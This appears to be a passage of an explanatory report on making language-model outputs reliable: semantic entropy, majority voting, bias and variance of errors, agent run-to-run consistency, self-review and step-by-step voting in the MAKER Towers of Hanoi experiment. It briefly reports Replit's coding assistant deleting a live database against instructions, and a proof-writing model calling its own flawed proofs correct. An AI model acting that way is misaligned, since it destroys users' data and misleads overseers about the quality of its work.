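The 2024 tests covered 30 combinations of task and model, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now mainly of historical interest. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning and used the probabilities of the exact words. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, when one sample gave only the year a television service started and the others gave the full date, it put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

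Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer passages. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers checked whether the new answers matched the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely true.

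Semantic entropy is meant to catch what its developers call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues later measured this limitation, in work described by Althoubi. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on errors that varied over fifteen samples, but 0.46 on errors that the model repeated in every sample. The second score is slightly worse than chance, because the method cannot distinguish a wrong answer the model always repeats from a right one it always repeats.

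In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), the researchers could not run the standard version on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because it needs the probabilities of the model's words and DeepSeek's interface did not supply them. They note that grouping by meaning typically fails on long chains of reasoning, so they applied such methods only to the answers.

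The formula above counts samples instead of using the missing probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well. The idea still works on short answers. Althoubi computed the entropy of eight final answers per question for eight open models, some of them reasoning models, and got average AUCs between 0.83 and 0.88. But those answers were numbers and letters, so they didn't need to be grouped by meaning.

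### How much voting helps newer models

As single answers have improved, the average benefit of voting has shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains on modern models level off after a few samples and sometimes reverse, while total compute keeps rising with every sample. It recommends saving the method for hard problems.

The average hides an exchange, because a vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the errors fixed and the right answers lost separately for methods that overrule a majority, and the same bookkeeping is useful for the vote itself. Ku supplies the numbers for a majority of five on the 1,037 law school questions:

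| Model | First answer right | Majority right | Errors fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |

In the table, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them, nearly two thirds. That doesn't support Ku's description of the leading models' errors as deterministic. Ku also dismisses gains of less than two percentage points as too small to matter, but going from 28 errors to 10 is a substantial improvement for an organisation that has to deal with each one. The vote does take five times as much computing.

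In the same data, disagreement between samples also flagged most of the errors. GPT-5 gave five identical answers on 92.8% of the questions, which leaves about 75 with some disagreement. The 18 corrected errors must be among those 75, because at least three other samples contradicted the first answer in each case. A reviewer who read only the disputed questions would therefore find at least 18 of the 28 errors in 7% of the material. At most 10 of the roughly 962 unanimous answers were wrong, or about 1%.

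These questions are older than the models, so the models may have seen some of them in training. On a newer test of 77 questions that none of the models could have seen, GPT-5 got two wrong, and the vote corrected neither.

Agreement among samples is much weaker evidence of a correct answer when the question is hard for the model. Ding analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in each run. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding's overall figures imply an error rate of about 65% in the remaining cases, so strong agreement made an answer only somewhat more likely to be correct. A smaller version of the model, told to reason step by step, got 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

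The samples came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed model versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern.

At the bottom of the range, voting makes a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and found that voting did this on 56.6% of them for one model and 65.7% for the other. These questions are real examples of the 40% question in the first table. Drawing fewer samples doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the vote noisier but leaves the wrong answer the most common one (*When Self-Consistency Hurts*,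 2026).

One remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tried seven such schemes on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weights changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the new answer was right in 56.3% of those.

Sometimes only a minority of the samples have the right answer. Ku trained a small model to score the quality of its own reasoning and kept the best-scoring of five samples, which raised accuracy on the 77 new questions to 63.6%, against 55.8% for a vote. On the nine questions that this method got right and the vote got wrong, only one or two of the five samples were right. This result is promising but rests on very few questions, and no way of choosing among samples can help when all of them are wrong.

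### Splitting error into bias and variance

How much repetition can achieve thus depends on how much of a model's error is variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

On the two-option question that a model gets right 70% of the time, its average score is 0.7 if right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. The error is the average squared distance of single scores from a perfect score of 1, which is 0.30. Bias² is the squared distance of the average score from 1, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The variance is the average squared distance of single scores from that average, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Variance therefore makes up 70% of the error. If the model got the question wrong every time, the variance would be zero and all of the error would be bias.

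The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks included GPQA, a general knowledge test called MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software. The researchers also asked how an AI system would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as when someone plans to disconnect it. They sampled each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some effects of wording as well as chance.

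Hägele and colleagues tested how repetition affects bias and variance by drawing 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini. In each sample, the model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so a group of ten had a tenth of the variance of a single sample. Bias did not change. Both results match what statistical theory predicts for independent samples.

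With enough samples, a vote rounds the average to 0 or 1, which can increase the error on questions where averaging reduces it. On the 70% question, averaging gives 0.7 and leaves the bias of 0.09, while a vote rounds 0.7 up to 1 and removes the bias. On the 40% question, averaging lowers the error from 0.60 to 0.36, but a vote rounds 0.4 down to 0 and raises the error to 1.

A supervisor can remove unstable errors by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer, and disagreement between the answers is a good reason to send an item for review. Neither method catches stable errors. If a model makes the same mistake all fifteen times, the vote returns that mistake and no disagreement prompts a review. Catching stable errors requires a different source of information, such as another model, a reference database or a person who knows the subject.

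### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study's most consistent finding is that variance makes up more of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. This held for every model and kind of task the researchers measured. Difficulty could explain part of it, since models reason longest about the hardest questions. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. A similar split of the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

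Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer to customers, did not have this effect. Accuracy improved and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An answer that took unusually long for its question is therefore a better candidate for a repeat than one that took long because the operator raised the budget.

As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the variance share fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not show it. Both kinds of error shrank with size, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly. Larger models will make fewer mistakes, but on hard work a supervisor can't assume that the remaining mistakes will be predictable.

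Althoubi's main result seems at first to conflict with this. Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, and Althoubi compared how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical in each mode. Identical wrong answers are harder to outvote. For the 32-billion-parameter version on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% with reasoning off to 49% with it on. It rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five sets of questions.

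Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short and split the whole error. Switching reasoning on may lead a model to settle on one wrong answer more often, and its answers may still scatter when the reasoning runs long.

The effect on voting was also smaller than expected from the coinciding errors. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, so the distribution of wrong answers mattered on fewer problems. On the mathematics set, voting removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

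### Agents and actions that can't be repeated

If errors become less stable as tasks get longer, repetition should be most useful for agents, models that carry out a series of actions such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Agents' results do vary a great deal between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 research assignments from the GAIA test and 26 simulated airline customer service requests from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it.

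They measure outcome consistency as

C = the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures, because the measure ignores whether the agent is any good. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Overall reliability, which also covers such things as calibration, improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steadily.

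Rewording mattered more here than on the law school test. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of every task. Most leading agents handled the reworded airline requests well, but several lost considerable accuracy on the open-ended GAIA tasks. The researchers suggest that slightly misreading a GAIA task can lead an agent to start a different search, and that later steps then compound the error.

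An average success rate doesn't show this kind of unreliability. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several runs. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run succeeds five times in a row on only 33% of tasks. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on this measure, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

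Voting works only if the operator can discard the losing attempts. Answering a law question five times takes a little computing, but five attempts to refund a customer may produce five refunds. Hägele and colleagues, who propose combining attempts as a remedy, note that it may be impractical when actions are irreversible.

An operator can sometimes separate the decision from the action, asking five times whether a refund is due and paying it once. The operator can also let the agent work five times on a copy of the system and apply only the winning result. Neither is simple over a long task, because once two runs have acted in a different order, they are in different situations and their tenth steps no longer answer the same question. Voting on each step before taking it avoids this problem if someone can divide the task into small enough steps.

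Without such an arrangement, the operator gets only one run. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The database would still have been deleted even if four other runs would have left it alone.

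## Having a model review its own work

People often ask a language model to check its answer. Unlike a vote, which compares several attempts, this check looks for faults in a single attempt. It could therefore catch a mistake that the model makes in every sample, if the model is better at recognising wrong answers than at avoiding them.

### Early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, with no outside hint about whether the first answer was right. After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate on every set of questions. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of these problems.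 When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so a review could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the review used the answer key, but fell to 74.7% without the key, which a real user wouldn't have. Voting also used computing more effectively. One round of review takes three calls to the model, and a vote over three independent answers raised an older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on the same problems.

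### Where review helps newer models

Review now helps more often, mainly where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to make a long formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts, and from a set of reasoning problems. All figures are shares of the whole set.

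| Questions | Model | Right at first | Right after review | Errors fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Expert exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Expert exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Reasoning problems | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |

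On the puzzles, review rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the exam, DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned more than half of its right answers but still gained right answers overall, because it had so many wrong ones to change. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with an independent second attempt, so part of that gain may come from guessing twice.

They suggest that Google's strongest models gained little because they had little room to improve. That is true of the puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro started at 97%, but not of the exam, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got two thirds of the questions wrong at first and review added only 1.2 points. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, describes another possible explanation: stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which their own review is especially bad at catching. If this is right, self-review will become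 less useful as models improve, but one model's result on one exam is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Review can also make results worse on tasks with no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues recommend treating a revision rate this high as a warning that the instructions need changing. An operator can monitor the revision rate without knowing the right answers.

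Reasoning models already do some reviewing before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point at which eight such models reached a possible answer in their written reasoning on mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also rechecked easy problems more than hard ones.

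### Errors that lead to more errors

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has all its earlier mistakes in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether such mistakes cause new ones in a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

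If a model is right with probability *p* at each step and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete without error with probability *s* is

H = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete 69 steps without an error in about half of its runs. In the experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did best among the models that answered without reasoning, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. Its accuracy on single steps also fell as the task went on.

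This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. But Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

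When a model works without reasoning, its errors can cluster in time, so an auditor who finds a wrong sum at step 40 has good reason to examine the later steps. The running total is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agents. Judging roughly and by hand, they estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks, involved something similar, such as an agent repeating an action that had already failed.

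One wrong figure can also cause a cluster of wrong results, even when every later step is sound. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to forgetting earlier information, using the wrong version of the data or inheriting a wrong intermediate result. Inherited errors were the most common of these causes. Better reasoning at the current step can't prevent them unless the model also goes back and checks its earlier work.

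Reasoning also gives less protection when a model works from a faulty draft. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with a wrong solution, and told them to verify it before writing their own. On 21 questions from a 2025 mathematics tournament, the wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8% and that of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 58.6% to 20.5%. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate its influence. In a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft in structure more than solutions they wrote without it did.

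The same thing happens when a model repeatedly revises its own work. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round in which it saw its previous attempt, while a vote over independent attempts became more accurate.

### When the error seems to be someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that misses its own error would notice the same error in someone else's words. Tsui put identical mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, the user's message might ask what 1 + 1 is and then state that the answer is 3. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

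The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had really made. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

One small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly answered 90.6% of the trivial questions when the user had made the mistake and 46.2% when the mistake was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It was generally close to zero for reasoning models, so the small model's result on trivial questions is an exception.

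Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. The example conversations that developers use to train ordinary models contain almost no cases of a writer correcting a mistake halfway through, while the examples for reasoning models contain many. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of the kind used for reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

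The benefit is also much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the errors they missed are probably bias errors, which the model can't recognise whoever seems to have made them.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found a similar attachment to earlier answers in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and chose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. It also gave contrary advice more weight than probability theory would justify. These two tendencies may help explain why models approve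 their own mistakes when nobody objects but drop right answers when the review instructions sound like criticism.

### What the reviewer should see

If the conversation biases the reviewer, the obvious remedy is to review the work in a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write repairs for faulty software and rate how likely each repair was to be correct. Tests established which repairs worked. The ratings separated good repairs from bad ones with an AUC of 0.99 when the repair appeared in a new conversation, 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply that contained it, and 0.92 when the model rated it in the following turn. A bad repair therefore outranked a good one about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 8% to 11% of the time in the original one.

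Telling the model that it or another model had written some insecure code made little difference to its ratings. The ratings depended instead on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, so asking a model to pretend that a colleague did the work probably achieves little. The bias also remained when the researchers removed the author's reasoning but left the code in place. A larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

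A new conversation removes this bias but doesn't make the reviewer more capable. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them under different conditions. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

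| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the work | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, sees the work and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. Song first reported a clear advantage over both, then withdrew part of that claim after finding that only the first of three runs supported it. Song also left out another run whose records could not be verified. Because Song planted the errors, the study may understate how much a new session helps a model catch its own mistakes.

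In every condition, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A second new session finds some of the errors the first one missed. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one with a review by a different model raised the share further.

Operators can also clear the context during long tasks. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running total, models stayed accurate for longer, and shorter histories worked better. This works because each total depends only on the previous one and the next word. On other long projects, an agent would lose information it needs unless someone splits the task so that each step includes all the context it needs. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first but used up their available context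 sooner, and Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

A model has to see a draft to review it, but seeing a faulty draft can make it harder to write a better one. In Khullar's experiment, a new conversation was enough for good judgments. But Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft misleads a model trying to improve on it. Removing the faulty parts first helped most models but didn't always restore their full accuracy. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error raised its accuracy on one set of problems from 17.5% to 40.6%. That was still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft, and the training made it worse at using correct drafts. Together, the two studies suggest having one new session judge the work and, if the work fails, having another redo it without seeing the rejected version, though neither study tested this combination.

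### Acting on the review

Even a correct review is useless if the model doesn't act on it. In *KellyBench* (2026), a test in which agents bet on football matches over a season, one agent wrote three separate critiques of its own strategy. In each, it correctly blamed its losses on assuming that a quarter of matches end in a draw and on overrating home advantage. *KellyBench* gives this as an example of agents failing to act on their own findings. Another agent said it would now run a command properly, then sent the same broken command again.

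Developers can train models to review themselves better. DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a separate verifier to grade them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that the proof writer, when asked to assess its own work in the same reply, tended to declare it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore began to reward honest assessment as well as good proofs:

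reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

Each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1. A model that writes a worthless proof scores 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A reviewer could also gain reward by inventing faults, so a further check tests whether the faults it lists are real.

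After this training, the model improved its proofs by reviewing them. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially as the researchers allowed more rounds of revision, up to eight attempts in all. The model could also use its own scores to pick out its better proofs. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof, so a human mathematician would know where to start.

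## Voting on every step of a million-step task

Two attempts at a thousand-step task will almost never match from beginning to end, so a vote over whole attempts will rarely produce a winner, and a reviewer would have to check a thousand steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took a vote after every step instead. Their system, MAKER, completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

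The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models, asked to write out the whole solution, mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error in a thousand moves, a model working alone would make about a thousand mistakes, any one of which would spoil the solution.

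### One move per call

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model answers with a move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt.

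Each call begins without any history, so the model's earlier mistakes can't lead to new ones the way they did in Sinha and colleagues' running totals. In the reasoning analysed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), 8.9% of steps after an error were wrong, compared with 3.1% of steps after a correct one.

### The race to a lead of k votes

For each move, MAKER keeps drawing samples until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If *k* is 3, three identical answers settle the move. If one of the first three disagrees, the score is 2 to 1, and the leading answer needs two more votes to win 4 to 1. MAKER therefore draws more samples for moves on which the answers disagree.

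The chance that the right answer wins is simple to work out in the worst case, when all the wrong answers are identical. Each sample is then right with probability *p* and otherwise adds a vote to the same rival. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, so this ratio also gives the overall odds, and

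P(step decided correctly) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

A task of *s* steps succeeds only if every step does, which has a probability of P^*s* if the steps are independent. Setting this equal to a target success rate *t* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

For 1,048,575 steps and a 95% chance of success, the numerator is about −16.83. If the model is right 99% of the time, the denominator is −4.60 and the ratio is 3.66, which rounds up to a *k* of 4. If the model is right 90% of the time, the denominator is −2.20 and the ratio is about 7.7, which rounds up to a *k* of 8. With 99% accuracy per sample, rounding up to a lead of four votes instead of down to three raises the chance of finishing the task without error from 34% to 99%.

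The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 99% accuracy, each additional vote in the required lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by 99, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of success.

| Chance that one sample is right | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
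|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) samples on average. The 20-disk puzzle would need about 4.3 million calls at 99% per-step accuracy and 10.5 million at 90%.

This economy depends on keeping the steps small. If one call covers *m* moves, two samples count as the same answer only if they agree on all *m*. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole task as

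cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*^(*m*−1) × (2*p* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of generating one move. At 99% accuracy per move, handling 100 moves in each call roughly doubles the cost of the puzzle. Handling 1,000 moves multiplies it by about 17,000, because so few of the samples are right from start to finish.

The formula for a single step also shows when the method fails. Suppose a model gets a certain step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of eight lowers it to 4%. As with voting on single questions, extra votes make the model's usual mistake more likely to win, unless the wrong votes are split among several answers.

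### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER also does not count an answer as a vote if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It discards the answer and draws a new sample. Programmers often write code to repair malformed answers, for instance by adding a missing bracket. Meyerson and colleagues decided against this after finding in preliminary tests that malformed answers were more likely to be wrong.

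Length was a strong warning sign of error, with the error rate rising sharply to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one such answer, the model treated a disk under the smallest one as free to move. It then found three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, and went over the same possibilities until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives a formula for how much any filter of this kind helps:

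odds after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass)

On the step that the model gets right 40% of the time, extra votes only make things worse. A filter that passed every right answer but only one wrong answer in ten would raise the odds of being right from 0.67 to 6.7. Then 87% of the remaining answers would be right, and voting would start to help.

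MAKER's format check also tests content. It rejects any position in which the disks numbered 1 to 20 don't each appear exactly once, since such a position must be wrong. Part of MAKER's reliability may come from this test. A comparable rule for bookkeeping would discard any entry whose debits and credits don't balance.

### Were the errors independent?

The formulas assume that a model which gets a step wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong on the next try. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, and stable errors would have appeared on the same moves in both runs. Most of the errors were evidently variance errors, even though the temperature was only 0.1, a setting that adds little randomness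 to the output.

However, a sample of 10,000 covers only 1% of the moves, so it can easily miss a few hard ones that could ruin the task even when the average error rate is very low. Suppose that ten moves in the puzzle had an accuracy of 60%, and that the wrong answers to each move were always the same. The sample would miss all ten about 91% of the time. With the three-vote lead used in the full run, voting would get each of these moves right with a probability of 77%, and all ten right with a probability of about 7%.

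The full run contained some unusually hard moves. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired malformed ones. Discarding long or malformed answers helped mainly by removing some of these shared errors. It barely changed the average error rate, because long answers were rare.

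The worst move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Both wrong answers came from reading one list backwards, so the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a pile of eleven, for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. The model wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

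Every other move was also correct. The run would have succeeded even under a simpler rule in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

### What the puzzle made easy

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They also knew the right answer to every move, which let them measure the model's accuracy in advance and choose *k* accordingly. The moves were all very similar, and a program could compare two answers character by character. Few office tasks have all of these features, and some have none.

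A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Discussing an earlier Apple study that used the same puzzle, Brooker (2025) wrote in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that it was more important to ask whether systems built with language models can play such games, and said they clearly can. He had asked an AI coding tool to build a Towers of Hanoi game. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code could solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study how reliably models can carry out long instructions.

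That is a fair reason for an experiment, but a business whose procedure can be written as a fixed rule should have a model write a program and then test it. Step-by-step voting is more useful when each step requires reading or judgment. But on such steps it is also harder to tell whether two answers match, and the model's accuracy is less likely to be uniform.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues removed the ready-made strategy. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones and combining the results. The system used voting to choose both the splits and the solutions. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above what a single call to the same model achieved. The system found the steps itself, though they were still arithmetic, with answers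 that are easy to compare.

### A shorter puzzle with harder steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that step-by-step voting failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. The player swaps the two colours by sliding or jumping checkers forward, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied a winning strategy and each call handled one move. An answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini finished the puzzle, alongside results for LEAD, the method the paper introduces.

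| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

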